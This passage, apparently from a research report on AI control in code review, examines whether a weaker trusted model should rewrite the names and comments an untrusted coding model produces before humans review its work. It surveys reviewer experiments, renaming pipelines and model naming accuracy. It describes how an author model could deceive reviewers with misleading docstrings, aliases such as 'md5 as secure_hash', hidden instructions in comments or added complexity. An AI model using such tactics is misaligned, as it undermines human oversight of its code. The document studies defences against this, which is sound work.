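One function returned the values that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion compared the function's result with a list that could contain repeats. Given `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returned `[1]`, but the assertion compared this with `[1, 1]` and failed. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

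Some participants also saw a comment describing the assertion. On average, comments did not significantly improve accuracy, although people spent longer on assertions that had them. This fits the large experiment by Nielebock and colleagues, in which comments made almost no difference to programming tasks.

Comments that left out a condition seem to have been worse than no comments. In the example with two lists, such a comment described the result as containing shared values in sorted order but omitted that it had no repeats. Participants who saw incomplete comments were less accurate than those who saw exact ones (p = 0.037), and more confident than those who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, but Kaufman and colleagues present that comparison only as an informal observation. They did not correct for multiple comparisons,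 so the loss of accuracy needs confirming.

If the result holds up, it matters for regeneration, because a weaker model can easily omit a condition when it summarizes code. Suppose the trusted model wrote that the session function "returns sessions based on their expiry time". That description is true but leaves out the five minutes. A reviewer might think they understood the function and stop examining it, and might have been better off with no description.

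In a smaller follow-up, ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases they read top-down, starting from the English description, which suggests why the wording matters. In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who wrongly accepted one.

This task is closer to code review than most of the comprehension experiments are, because participants had to decide whether there was an error at all. But they judged the assertion assuming the function was correct, whereas a reviewer has to allow for errors in the code, the comments and the tests.

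### Reasons, readability and rank

Reviewers increasingly see text from AI reviewers as well as from code authors, and regenerated comments would also be AI-written text about someone else's code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) studied how the amount of explanation affects people's decisions. Their 34 participants reviewed nine real code changes, each with an AI model's recommendation to accept or reject it. The recommendation came alone, with a list of reasons, or with the reasons plus detailed notes on particular lines.

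| What accompanied the recommendation | Decisions that agreed with it | Average trust score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% | 3.41 |
| Reasons | 89.2% | 3.77 |
| Reasons and detailed notes | 77.5% | 3.99 |

People agreed with the AI's recommendations significantly more often when they came with reasons. Adding detailed notes seemed to reduce agreement, even though participants said they trusted that version most. The reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra detail gave people more to check and more grounds for objecting. In their written answers, participants questioned the AI's reasoning only when they had the detailed notes.

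As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI's advice was never wrong. Its recommendation always matched what had happened to the change in the original project, so reviewers' decisions matched the real outcome more often when they agreed with the AI more. This experiment therefore can't show whether reasons would have been as persuasive if the advice had been bad. It does suggest that a team should not use reviewers' stated trust to measure how much regenerated comments influence them.

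Readability was the most common reason participants gave for their decisions, both to accept changes and to reject them. It is a legitimate concern, but it means that clear names and tidy comments can help a change get accepted even if its logic is wrong. Regeneration would not remove that advantage. If the trusted model writes well, it could make a flawed change more readable and easier to accept.

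Some direct evidence shows that signals of authority can sway reviewers, though it concerns labels describing the author, not comments. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the review page randomly named the author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and stated whether the author had used AI. Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its author was labelled as senior. The AI label made no detectable difference.

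The effect of seniority was small, at about 0.15 on a standardised scale that combined the three ratings. Seniority had no measurable effect on how many comments the engineers left on the code, and Butler and colleagues did not ask them to accept or reject anything. So the experiment shows that a sign of status can improve a reviewer's opinion of code, but not that it makes reviewers miss more defects. A comment such as "approved by the security team" might have a stronger effect because it refers to the code, or a weaker one because the author could have made it up.

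Reviewers may not be aware of such signals. Butler and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study of pull requests in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture but only 2% reported doing so. This is another reason to doubt surveys in which reviewers say they ignore what an AI author has written about its own code.

If the review tool labels the new comments as coming from a "trusted model", reviewers may defer to the label and check them less carefully than they would have checked the author model's comments. A label such as "machine-written description, may contain errors" would be safer, although none of these experiments tested one.

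### How often agents' descriptions are wrong

Text that disagrees with code is a much older problem than AI coding. Kaufman and colleagues describe several tools that researchers built to find such disagreements. iComment works out rules from comments and checks whether the code follows them, while @TComment generates tests from the written documentation of Java code. Either the text or the code could be wrong when they disagree, so a mismatch can be a sign of a bug.

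The largest count for AI agents comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They compared the title and description of 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub with the code changes in each, and found a high mismatch in 406 (1.7%). They did not examine comments inside the code.

With so many pull requests, Gong and colleagues relied on an automatic score made up of three simpler ones, each between 0 and 1:

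- The scope score, *s*<sub>scope</sub>, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- The file score, *s*<sub>files</sub>, measures whether the agent changed the types of file that the description mentions. A description that mentions new tests scores badly if no test file changed.
- The task score, *s*<sub>task</sub>, measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

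The overall score is a weighted average:

*s* = 0.3 *s*<sub>scope</sub> + 0.4 *s*<sub>files</sub> + 0.3 *s*<sub>task</sub>

A pull request counted as a high mismatch if its score fell below 0.61. To check the method, two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and judged whether the descriptions matched. The score's precision was 0.742, so about three-quarters of the pull requests it flagged were mismatched. Its recall was 0.548, so it flagged only 55% of the clear mismatches the researchers had found.

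Applying those two rates to the whole collection would raise the estimate from 1.7% to about 2.4%. This correction is rough because the 600 pull requests were not a simple random sample and the researchers chose the cutoff using similar labelled examples.

A bigger limitation is that the score is not designed to detect subtle errors. The pull request for the session function, titled "Drop expired sessions", would probably score well even though the title is wrong about what the code does. Its title and code change are both short, it mentions no file that the agent failed to edit, and its wording suits the task. So the 1.7% estimates how often descriptions are obviously wrong, and we can learn little from it about the kind of error that regeneration is meant to address.

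Gong and colleagues manually sorted 432 pull requests with partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by type of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description listed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which can mislead a reviewer even when everything the description states is true, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

Developers accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The accepted high-mismatch pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the other accepted ones. The data can't establish whether reviewers noticed the bad descriptions and rejected the changes because of them.

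Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 high-mismatch pull requests. Developers accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents, acceptance works out at roughly 62% for high-mismatch pull requests and 82% for the rest, which reduces the gap from about 52 percentage points to about 20.

Some of the flagged pull requests may also have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains code changes and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" ("work in progress"). A developer would reject an empty change whatever its description. The link between mismatch and rejection remained after Gong and colleagues accounted for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent, but they could not account for the quality of the code, and an agent that fails at a task may produce both bad code and a bad description.

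The low acceptance rate is also no evidence that reviewers can resist misleading text. If the score doesn't detect that a description is wrong, the pull request counts as low-mismatch, and developers accepted 80% of those.

### Complexity, which renaming leaves in place

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026) concerns an influence that regeneration can't remove. In the experiment, 385 developers judged proposed edits like those that a participant in a GitHub review can post in the discussion and others can accept with one click.

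Rahman and colleagues report that developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was more complex, which is consistent with Singh and colleagues' expectation that more complex code would put a greater mental load on reviewers. Among the experiments here, this is the most direct evidence that something other than correctness changes what reviewers accept, though it does not concern comments.

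Regeneration changes a program's names and comments but not its structure. If the author model spreads the expiry calculation over four functions and several nested conditions, the regenerated version will have the same functions and conditions. Good names could make them easier to follow, but the reviewer would still have to keep track of all the steps. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, scrambling the order of a function's steps reduced students' accuracy more than replacing its names did, which suggests a similar limit.

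Complexity doesn't explain every missed error. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, the incorrect assertions were slightly more complex than the correct ones, but this did not explain why people had difficulty recognising them. Still, a team that regenerates comments and names without limiting the code's complexity could leave a more important influence on reviewers in place. An author model trained to win approval could also learn to rely on complexity if its comments no longer reached the reviewer.

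### Comments written to win approval

None of these experiments measured how human reviewers respond to comments that a model has optimised to persuade them. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT only for meaningful comments. Kaufman and colleagues varied how accurate the comments were, not how persuasive. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model was rewarded only for passing tests, so persuasive comments would not have increased its reward. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight related studies of AI-generated code, which dealt with matters such as author labels, complexity and access to an AI assistant. None of those studies varied the comments to see whether they would persuade people.

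The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained a model to argue for its answers. As in code review, participants could check the argument against the source, and their acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 percentage points. But they had only three minutes to read a passage of several thousand words. A reviewer with enough time to read a short function should be harder to mislead.

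Experiments on AI persuasion in conversation are a poorer guide. In a conversation, a model can find out what someone is unsure about, respond to their objections and try again if an argument fails, whereas a comment is fixed before the reviewer reads it. Conversations about politics or charity also often depend on values or on facts that people can't check immediately, while the code that contradicts a false comment may be on the next line. Both differences suggest that comments would be less persuasive than conversation.

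Comments might also do more harm than this comparison suggests. People in a debate usually know that someone is trying to change their mind, but a reviewer may read a docstring as neutral documentation. A comment can also succeed just by stopping a busy reviewer from looking closely at one line, without changing their values or beliefs about the world. The success of persuasion in conversation therefore makes persuasive comments a plausible risk, but we can't use it to estimate how many more defects reviewers would miss.

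## Which names and comments can be changed without changing the program

Most local variable names and explanatory comments are easy to regenerate without changing the program's behaviour. This is harder when other code looks up a name by its spelling, or when a comment is an instruction to a compiler or a test tool.

### Consistent renaming

To rename a variable safely, a tool has to give its declaration and every use of that declaration the same new name. The new name must also not collide with another name in scope, meaning the part of the program where that name applies. Computer scientists call this alpha-renaming. The following version of the session function, shown without its docstring, is a correct example:

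```python
def refresh_valid_sessions(sessions, now):
    grace_seconds = 300
    return [session for session in sessions
            if session.expiry + grace_seconds > now]
```

The next version is wrong, because it gives `safe_margin` a name that already belongs to the current time:

```python
def refresh_valid_sessions(sessions, now):
    now = 300
    return [s for s in sessions if s.expiry + now > now]
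```

The assignment overwrites the current time with 300, so the comparison tests whether the expiry time plus 300 is greater than 300. That is true of any positive expiry time, so the function keeps every session forever. It produces no error message and would pass a test that only checks whether valid sessions survive. In this mistake, which programmers call "capture", the last `now` refers to the margin instead of the parameter.

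Two variables can share a name without capture. Cohen (2016), in *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct*, gives the example of a program with a global variable `x` and a function whose parameter is `y`. If the function returns `y + x`, renaming `x` to `y` produces `y + y`, and the parameter captures the reference to the global variable. If it returns `y + 1`, it never uses the global variable, so the same renaming is harmless. Every use must still refer to the same declaration as before, a property that *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) calls name binding preservation.

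Cohen wrote a computer-checked proof that his method of renaming a global variable preserves the behaviour of a C program. The proof assumes that outside libraries neither use the variable nor already have something with the new name. Renaming a local variable avoids that problem, because a library can't refer to it by name.

The renaming tools that programmers use every day are less dependable. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested Rope, a library that restructures Python code automatically. They made 1,152 attempts to rename, move or otherwise restructure parts of one open-source project and found 29 bugs. In some cases Rope renamed a method but not the calls to it.

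A renaming tool may accept a name it should refuse. When Oliveira and colleagues renamed methods to Python's reserved words, all 150 attempts introduced errors. When they used names that the project already had for fields, 39 of 150 did. These rates don't show how often renaming fails in ordinary use, because the researchers picked names that were likely to cause trouble. Rope's developers replied to one report that avoiding name conflicts was the user's responsibility, so a team that regenerates names should check for conflicts itself.

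*On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021), a survey of research on restructuring code, points out that some tools have the opposite fault and refuse safe renamings. This fault does much less harm in regeneration, because the trusted model can propose another name. A team should therefore prefer a strict tool.

### The names in the session function

The easiest names to change are `safe_margin` and `s`, which exist only inside the function. A tool can find every use of them by reading these few lines.

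`sessions` and `now` are parameters, and Python lets callers pass parameters by name, as in `refresh_valid_sessions(sessions=active, now=t)`. If a tool renames `now` to `current_time` and misses that call, the call fails. Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues (2018) explain in *PEP 570*, a proposal that Python later adopted, that once a caller has used the name of a library function's parameter, changing that name is a breaking change. Their proposal lets programmers put a slash in the parameter list to stop callers from passing the parameters before it by name. If the function began `def refresh_valid_sessions(sessions, now, /)`, the tool could rename both parameters without breaking any calls. The tool can't add the slash itself, since that would change which calls work.

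`expiry` is a field of the session objects, which another file defines. To rename it, a tool would have to find every place the service uses it. Python programs often don't declare what kind of object a variable holds, so the tool may not be able to tell whether `item.expiry` in another file belongs to a session or to a discount voucher.

Other files also call `refresh_valid_sessions`, and some references to it may be outside the code. For example, a scheduler's configuration file might identify the function to run every hour by its name in plain text.

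Local variable names are the easiest to change, but they probably help readers least. Parameter names seem to matter more, and function names may too. A tool that changed only local variable names would leave the most influential names as the author model wrote them.

This is less of a problem for new code. If the pull request introduces `refresh_valid_sessions`, most or all of the callers are in the same pull request, and a tool can rename the function and its parameters in all of them. After the merge, other code will start to rely on the names, so a misleading public name is easiest to correct during review, unless someone asked the author model for that exact name.

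### Names in data, strings and libraries

Some programs use text to look up a field or function while running, which programmers call reflection. In Python, `getattr(session, "expiry")` fetches the same value as `session.expiry`. A tool that renames the field must also change the text, which it may miss if the program assembles it from parts, such as `"exp" + "iry"`.

Renaming a field can also stop a program from reading saved data. Suppose the service stores each session in a file as a record with the labels `user` and `expiry`, which it takes from the field names. If a tool renames `expiry` to `expires_at`, the new program will look for a label that the old records don't have. The tests may all pass, because they create new sessions and read them back under the new name, but the live service would fail when it opened older records. The same can happen with database columns if a program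 derives their names from field names.

Programming languages also give some names a special meaning. In Python, a method called `__lt__` defines what the less-than sign does for a type of object. Oliveira and colleagues had Rope rename one such method to `compare`, which describes it well. Rope changed the name consistently, but the program stopped with an error when it tried to compare two objects.

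Names from outside libraries should stay as they are, because the project doesn't control them. The three tools used in *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) deliberately make Java programs hard to read, but even they normally leave library names alone. So does the standard version of Face/Off, which Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built to rename identifiers in experiments on language models. In a separate test, they replaced library names by adding a line that gave the library function a new local name. That would work poorly for code review, because the reviewer would be reading a line that isn't in the program.

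Keeping library names also helps the reviewer, because the author model didn't choose them. But an author model can give a library function a local nickname:

```python
from hashlib import md5 as secure_hash
```

MD5 is a hash function that is no longer secure, and a reviewer who sees only the alias `secure_hash` further down the file wouldn't know that the code uses MD5. The tool should change the alias back to `md5`, which it can do without a model.

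### Comments and docstrings that have effects

A program that deletes every comment can break code in some languages. Go Wiki's *Comments*, a page maintained by the developers of the Go programming language, lists many comments that Go's own tools obey. They include:

| Comment | Effect |
|---|---|
| `//go:build linux` | Go includes the file only when it builds the program for Linux |
| `//go:embed templates` | Go copies the contents of the `templates` folder into the finished program |
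| `//export CName` | Code written in C can call the Go function that follows |
| `//line foo.src:10` | Error messages refer to line 10 of another file, `foo.src` |
| `// #include <stdio.h>` directly above `import "C"` | Go's tool for working with C treats the comment as C code |

Without its `//go:build` comment, a file meant only for Linux would also be included in the Windows version. The same would happen if a model tidied the comment by adding a space between the slashes and `go:`, because Go would then ignore it. Adding an English explanation directly above `import "C"` would make the explanation part of the C code and probably stop the program from building.

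Python has fewer comments of this kind, but its docstrings can contain tests. Suppose the session function had this docstring:

```python
    """Keep only the sessions that have not expired.

    >>> refresh_valid_sessions([], now=0)
    []
    """
```

According to its official documentation, Python's built-in testing tool *doctest* runs the text after `>>>` and compares the result with the line below. If the pipeline renames `now in the function but not in the example, the test fails. But if the trusted model writes a new docstring without the example, the test disappears and nothing fails. By default, the tool prints nothing whether all the examples pass or there are none. So the pipeline should copy these examples into the new docstring, changing only the names, and check that the number of tests stays the same.

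Other comments control checking tools. A type checker looks for mismatched data, such as text where a function needs a number, without running the program. The comment `# type: ignore` makes it skip a line. Python's *ast* documentation shows that the structured form Python creates from source code has a place for such comments, but not for ordinary ones. Removing the comment wouldn't change what the program does, but it could make an automatic check fail and block the merge. The reviewer should also see the comment, because it marks a place where the author model has turned a check off.

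Some command-line programs print their docstring when a user asks for help, so rewriting it changes the program's output. The Python library docopt also parses the docstring to determine which options a program accepts.

The pipeline therefore needs a list of the special comments for each language and tool that the project uses. It should keep those comments unchanged and show them to the reviewer. When it is unclear whether a comment has an effect, keeping it is safer for the program but may let some of the author model's wording reach the reviewer.

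### A pipeline that leaves the logic alone

A team could regenerate a file in these steps:

1. A program parses the file into a syntax tree, which represents the code as nested parts, such as a function that contains a comparison. It records the position of every name and comment.
2. It lists the declarations that are safe to rename. Library names, special names such as `__lt__` and names that existing code relies on stay off the list. Comments with effects stay fixed too.
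3. The trusted model reads the code and returns only a name map and the text of the new comments.
4. The program rejects any new name that is a reserved word or collides with another name, and asks for a replacement.
5. It inserts the accepted names and comments at the recorded positions.
6. It compares the syntax trees of the original and regenerated files.
7. It builds both versions and runs the same tests on them.
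8. It stores the original file and the name map with the review.

The name map should list declarations, not just spellings. Two functions in one file might each have a variable called `count`, one for users and one for errors, and a plain search-and-replace would give both the same new name. The Java programs that Queyrut and colleagues studied contain more extreme cases, in which `a` is both a class and a variable on the same line. They gave each declaration its own ID to keep track of what each `a` meant. A map for the session function could do the same:

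| ID | Declared in | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `refresh_valid_sessions`, line 3 | `safe_margin` | `grace_seconds` |
| 2 | `refresh_valid_sessions`, line 4 | `s` | `session` |

In blind regeneration the trusted model would see the IDs but not the old names.

The program should edit the original text at recorded positions, which leaves the rest of the file untouched. Cohen's prototype instead prints a new file from the tree, which loses the comments and layout.

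The trusted model never retypes the logic, so it can't change a `>` to a `>=`, even if it follows instructions that the author model has hidden in a comment. At worst, it could then write misleading names and comments.

Inserting the trusted model's text carelessly can break the code. If a docstring contains three quotation marks in a row, Python ends the docstring there and tries to read the rest as code. A comment with a line break causes the same problem unless each line starts with a hash sign. The tree comparison in step 6 would catch both mistakes.

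### Checking that only the words have changed

Comparing syntax trees is an established safeguard. Black, a popular Python code formatter, compares a file's syntax trees from before and after reformatting, as Black's *The uncompromising code formatter* explains. The comparison allows a few differences, such as spacing inside docstrings. A comparison for regeneration has to allow more, because regeneration changes names and whole docstrings.

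But the comparison can't simply ignore names. The faulty version of the session function, with `now = 300`, has the same tree as the original apart from its names, so a check that ignored them would approve it. The program should instead number the declarations in the order they appear and replace every use with the number of its declaration. In the original function, `sessions` becomes `d1`, `now` becomes `d2`, `safe_margin` becomes `d3` and `s` becomes `d4`. The comparisons then look like this:

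```
original             d4.expiry + d3 > d2
correct renaming     d4.expiry + d3 > d2
faulty renaming      d3.expiry + d2 > d2
```

The check rejects the faulty version, which has only three declarations because `now` and the margin have become one variable. *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)* (2014) describes an algorithm that can find and repair such errors. It compares which declaration each name refers to before and after a change, renames variables to undo any capture, and repeats the comparison until it finds no more.

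Shen and colleagues used similar checks in one of their experiments, confirming that each renamed program still parsed and compiled and matched the original apart from the new name. But in their main experiments, automatic renaming sometimes failed and they had to finish it by hand. If a renaming fails in code review, the pipeline can keep the old name or show a neutral one on the reviewer's screen.

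Matching trees are strong evidence that renaming local variables hasn't changed the program, but much weaker evidence when something outside the file relies on the name. Renaming `__lt__` to `compare` throughout a project would pass the comparison, because each use still matches its declaration. Oliveira and colleagues detected that error by running a type checker on the project before and after the change and looking for new kinds of error. The type checker reported that the less-than sign no longer worked for those objects.

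Running the same tests on both versions can reveal other problems. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* describes a tool by Soares and colleagues that generates such tests automatically. But tests only cover the situations they create, so they may miss saved records with an old label, a name that the program assembles from text, or a customer's program that passes `now` by name. If a renaming could affect any of these, it is better not to make it.

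None of these checks shows whether the new words are accurate. A map that renamed `safe_margin` to `session_count` would pass all of them, as would a docstring that incorrectly described the function as sorting the sessions.

### Which version to merge

If the team merges the author model's file and only shows the regenerated version to the reviewer, most of the technical risk goes away because nobody runs the regenerated version. The review tool could show a clearer name for `refresh_valid_sessions` or `expiry` without breaking anything, although a reviewer who searched the codebase for the displayed name wouldn't find it. The tool would still have to prevent capture, or the reviewer would be judging different logic from the code being merged.

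The disadvantage is that the misleading docstring enters the codebase, where people and AI models will read it. Reviewers of the next pull request that changes the function will also see the old wording in the surrounding code, unless the tool hides it again.

If the team merges the regenerated file, the trusted model's mistakes enter the codebase instead, but the reviewer has had a chance to notice them. The size of the change is a greater practical problem. Reviewers normally look at a diff, which shows only the lines that differ from the existing code. If a pull request changes five lines of a 400-line file and the trusted model rewrites every name and comment in it, the diff could cover most of the file. The five lines changed by the original pull request would be hard to find, and colleagues working on the same file would have to reconcile their changes with hundreds of new names. Since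 a model may choose different words each time, the next pull request could change them all again. Black's documentation advertises small diffs as a way to speed up review.

The best choice for most projects is to merge the regenerated version, but have the trusted model rewrite only the names of new local variables and functions, and any comments the pull request adds or edits. Existing names would stay the same. The team then has to build and test the regenerated file, because that is what will run.

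Projects that rely heavily on reflection or on names in saved data may prefer to merge code that has the original names and the new comments. Misleading local names would then remain, but the risk of breaking the program would be much lower.

The team needs the stored name map during the review, whichever version it merges. If the reviewer writes "why does `grace_seconds` exist?", the author model won't find that name in its own file, so the tool has to translate the question into one about `safe_margin`. Translating back is reliable because a correct renaming loses no information. Cohen proved that reversing his renaming restores the original program. However, a tool can recover the original comments only from the stored copy of the original file.

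## How well a weaker model can do the rewriting

The trusted model can misunderstand the code and describe it wrongly, or understand the code and still repeat the author model's wording. With the session function, it might write that sessions end five minutes early, when they actually last five minutes too long. Or it might work out the timing correctly and still rename `safe_margin` to `safety_buffer`.

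The text that helps a model understand the code also gives it something to repeat, so reducing misunderstanding can increase repetition, and vice versa. Most of the evidence on understanding comes from experiments in which researchers remove a program's names and ask a model to restore them. The most direct evidence on repetition is one small case study.

### Restoring names that a tool has removed

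Companies often replace the names in a program with meaningless ones to make the program harder for competitors to read. Queyrut and colleagues tested how well language models can reverse this, a task that resembles blind regeneration because the model has to infer names from the logic. They ran 51 recent Java projects through three renaming tools, which gave them about 176,000 methods. For each method, they told the model which identifiers the tool had replaced and asked for new names.

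Qwen3-30B and OLMo 3.1-32B are small enough for a team to run on its own hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in July 2026, is considerably stronger. All three seldom restored a name exactly:

| Model | Exact matches, method alone | Exact matches, with its class and neighbouring methods |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 4.63% | 6.46% |
| Qwen | 5.67% | 8.42% |
| DeepSeek | 9.86% | 16.42% |

The 16.42% was the best overall result. When a search tool supplied related code from the rest of the project, DeepSeek restored 32.93% of field names, 10.43% of method names and 13.26% of class names. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that class names are hard because they often refer to ideas defined in other files.

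Giving the model more code did not always help. OLMo gained almost nothing from extra code once it had an outline of the class. DeepSeek chose better names when it saw the whole class, but it became 16 to 20 percentage points worse at working out which identifiers the tool had replaced. Regeneration doesn't require the model to do that second task, because an ordinary program keeps the list of names to change. Still, the drop suggests that a team shouldn't simply give the trusted model as much of the codebase as will fit.

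Names also tended to get worse as methods got longer. DeepSeek averaged 61% on a score for similarity of meaning for methods with eight replaced field names and 49% for methods with 32, although only 15 methods had that many. If the same happens in regeneration, reviewers will get the worst names in long functions, where they most need good ones.

This experiment was harder than blind regeneration in one important respect, because the tools had replaced names throughout each project. In a pull request, much of the surrounding code is older and keeps its names. One surviving name can make a large difference, as the last line of the session function shows with and without the field name `expiry`:

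```python
return [v3 for v3 in v0 if v3.expiry + v2 > v1]
return [v3 for v3 in v0 if v3.a + v2 > v1]
```

A model can infer from the line with `expiry` that `v1` is a time and `v2` is a duration. The other line tells it only that the code adds two quantities and compares the sum with a third.

Queyrut and colleagues also turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison between models fair, which a team would have no reason to do. But they did not test local variables and parameters, which are the easiest names to change, so their percentages don't apply directly to those.

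### Why a different name can be just as good

Exact match is a harsh standard because any name spelled differently from the original counts as a failure. In one method, Qwen restored three of five names exactly, but its other two suggestions, `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, count as failures. Few reviewers would be worse off with `logger` than with `log`.

People rarely choose the same name either. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, gave 234 students and professional developers short programming scenarios and asked them to name the variables and functions. For each item, the researchers estimated the probability that two people would choose the same name. They squared the share of people who had chosen each name and added the results:

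*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *p*<sub>k</sub>²

If 50% of people chose `size`, 30% chose `length` and 20% chose `file_size`, the probability that two people chose the same name would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. Across 47 cases, the median probability was only 6.9%, with a range from under 3% to almost 65%. The highest value was for a data structure representing a maze, which most people called `maze`.

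In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), Alpern, Lazer and colleagues used a method closer to blind regeneration. They showed people Python code with single-letter variable names and asked for better ones. Again, two people were unlikely to choose the same name.

Alpern and colleagues wrote the program for one experiment themselves because they expected it to be hard to find existing code that people could understand without comments or variable names. For another, they took short functions from general-purpose libraries, and one researcher tried naming the variables before they chose the final three functions. Some real code may therefore be hard for anyone, including a strong model, to name once its comments and original names are removed.

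So a model that matches the original name 16% of the time could be choosing names about as well as a person would. The comparison with 6.9% doesn't prove this, because names are easier to match for things that have a conventional one. Many programmers would call a logging object `logger`, but Feitelson and colleagues also asked about things with no conventional name, such as the monthly limit on a credit card's benefit points.

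For a reviewer, a name's clarity matters more than whether someone else would have chosen it. Feitelson and colleagues found that people mostly agreed on what a given name meant. Of 100 people who saw a function called `arrangeFilesByName`, 98 said it sorts files. People agreed less about details. Shown `pay(hours, rate)`, 49 people thought the function calculates an amount and 36 thought it transfers the money. A reviewer would need to know which, so even a good name needs a docstring that states what the function changes.

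Some researchers give partial credit for names with similar meanings, but those scores are hard to interpret. DeepSeek's best average similarity in the Java experiment was 60.44%. An older tool that restored no names exactly still scored 44.60%, although on a different selection of methods. A similar name can also badly mislead a reviewer, as when `unlock` appears in place of `lock`. A team would most want to know how often a model's names are false, which neither exact match nor similarity measures.

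### Training a model for the task

A small model can improve a great deal with training. In *Neural Variable Name Repair*, Bagade, Baraya and colleagues (2025) hid one local variable or parameter name in each of 200 C++ functions and asked Llama 3.1 8B to supply it. With eight billion parameters, the model was small even by 2025 standards.

| Version of the model | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 6.1% |
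| Instructions and three examples | 10.4% |
| Trained on about 31,000 functions | 43.1% |
| Trained, with another model choosing among ten suggestions | 46.0% |

Without training, the model tended to suggest names such as `data`, `value` and `list`, even when the code clearly supported a more specific name. These names are unlikely to mislead a reviewer, but they are too vague for the reviewer to notice when they don't match the logic.

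The figures for the trained model probably overstate how well it would do in blind regeneration. Bagade and colleagues hid only one name at a time, so the model could use all the others as clues, and some of the hidden names were loop counters such as `i` and `j`. Training also rewards the model for giving code its usual name, which could be a disadvantage in review because that name can hide an unusual feature. Many functions that compare an expiry time with the current time do remove expired items, and a model trained on them might describe the session function that way too.

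Better instructions may also help. Feitelson and colleagues taught people to choose a name in three steps: decide which concepts it should include, choose a word for each, and put the words together. Two independent judges preferred these names by two to one over names that other people chose without the method. Alpern and colleagues also found that the method improved names, but that asking for longer and more detailed names did not. A team could give the trusted model the same three steps, though these experiments tested only people.

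There is some evidence that restored names help human readers. Queyrut and colleagues describe a user study by Pal and colleagues of VarBERT, a model that restores variable names in decompiled code. Readers' comprehension scores rose from 55.49% to 66.67% with the model's names. But the study used only functions in which VarBERT had restored at least 75% of the names correctly, so it shows that accurate names are useful but doesn't show that a model usually produces them.

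Dhakal, Su and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure in which GPT-4o rewrites existing code comments (*AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement*). They then trained a smaller model to imitate it, so that a company could rewrite comments without sending its code elsewhere. In their evaluation, the procedure improved comments on the aspects of quality they had identified earlier in the research. This is encouraging for a weaker trusted model. But the procedure starts from an existing comment, as informed regeneration does, and the rewritten comment can be clearer than the original while still repeating a false statement from it.

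A team considering regeneration should measure how accurately the trusted model describes the team's own code. The team could check a sample of the model's comments against the code, counting false statements and missing conditions separately. Separate counts are useful because, in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, incomplete comments made programmers more confident without making them more accurate.

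### How much models rely on names

Shen and colleagues measured what happens to a model's understanding when names are missing or wrong. In one test, a model read a short piece of code and a description and decided whether they matched. Half of the descriptions belonged to other code, so guessing would give 50%. Three of the models gave these results:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
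|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

Placeholders reduced accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and misleading names by 17 to 23.

A team might want an AI judge to do this same task, checking each regenerated docstring against the code before a person sees it. These results suggest that the judge should not see the names the author model chose. When the names were misleading, GPT-4o-mini accepted 39% of the correct descriptions, down from 77% with the original names. Llama 3 accepted 18% of the incorrect descriptions, up from none.

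In another test, the models chose between the correct description and one that suited the misleading names. With placeholders, all three models in the table were right almost 99% of the time, about as often as with the original names. With misleading names, they were right 73% to 79% of the time. The models could therefore reject the wrong description using the code's logic, but misleading names made them choose it more often.

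This is good evidence for hiding the author model's names, but choosing between two descriptions is easier than writing one. When the models summarised code in a sentence, placeholders lowered their scores almost as much as misleading names did. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 with the original names, 14.4 with placeholders and 13.7 with misleading names. The score counts words shared with the original documentation, which often uses the same words as the names, so some of the drop may reflect different wording rather than mistakes.

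Names mattered much less when the surrounding code made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues asked models for the data type of 317 variables, such as whether each held a number or a list, in code that showed the type. Hiding or changing a variable's name changed accuracy by at most about three points, in no consistent direction. A trusted model may therefore be fairly reliable about mechanical facts, such as the session function adding 300 to something, but it is more likely to be wrong about the purpose of the addition.

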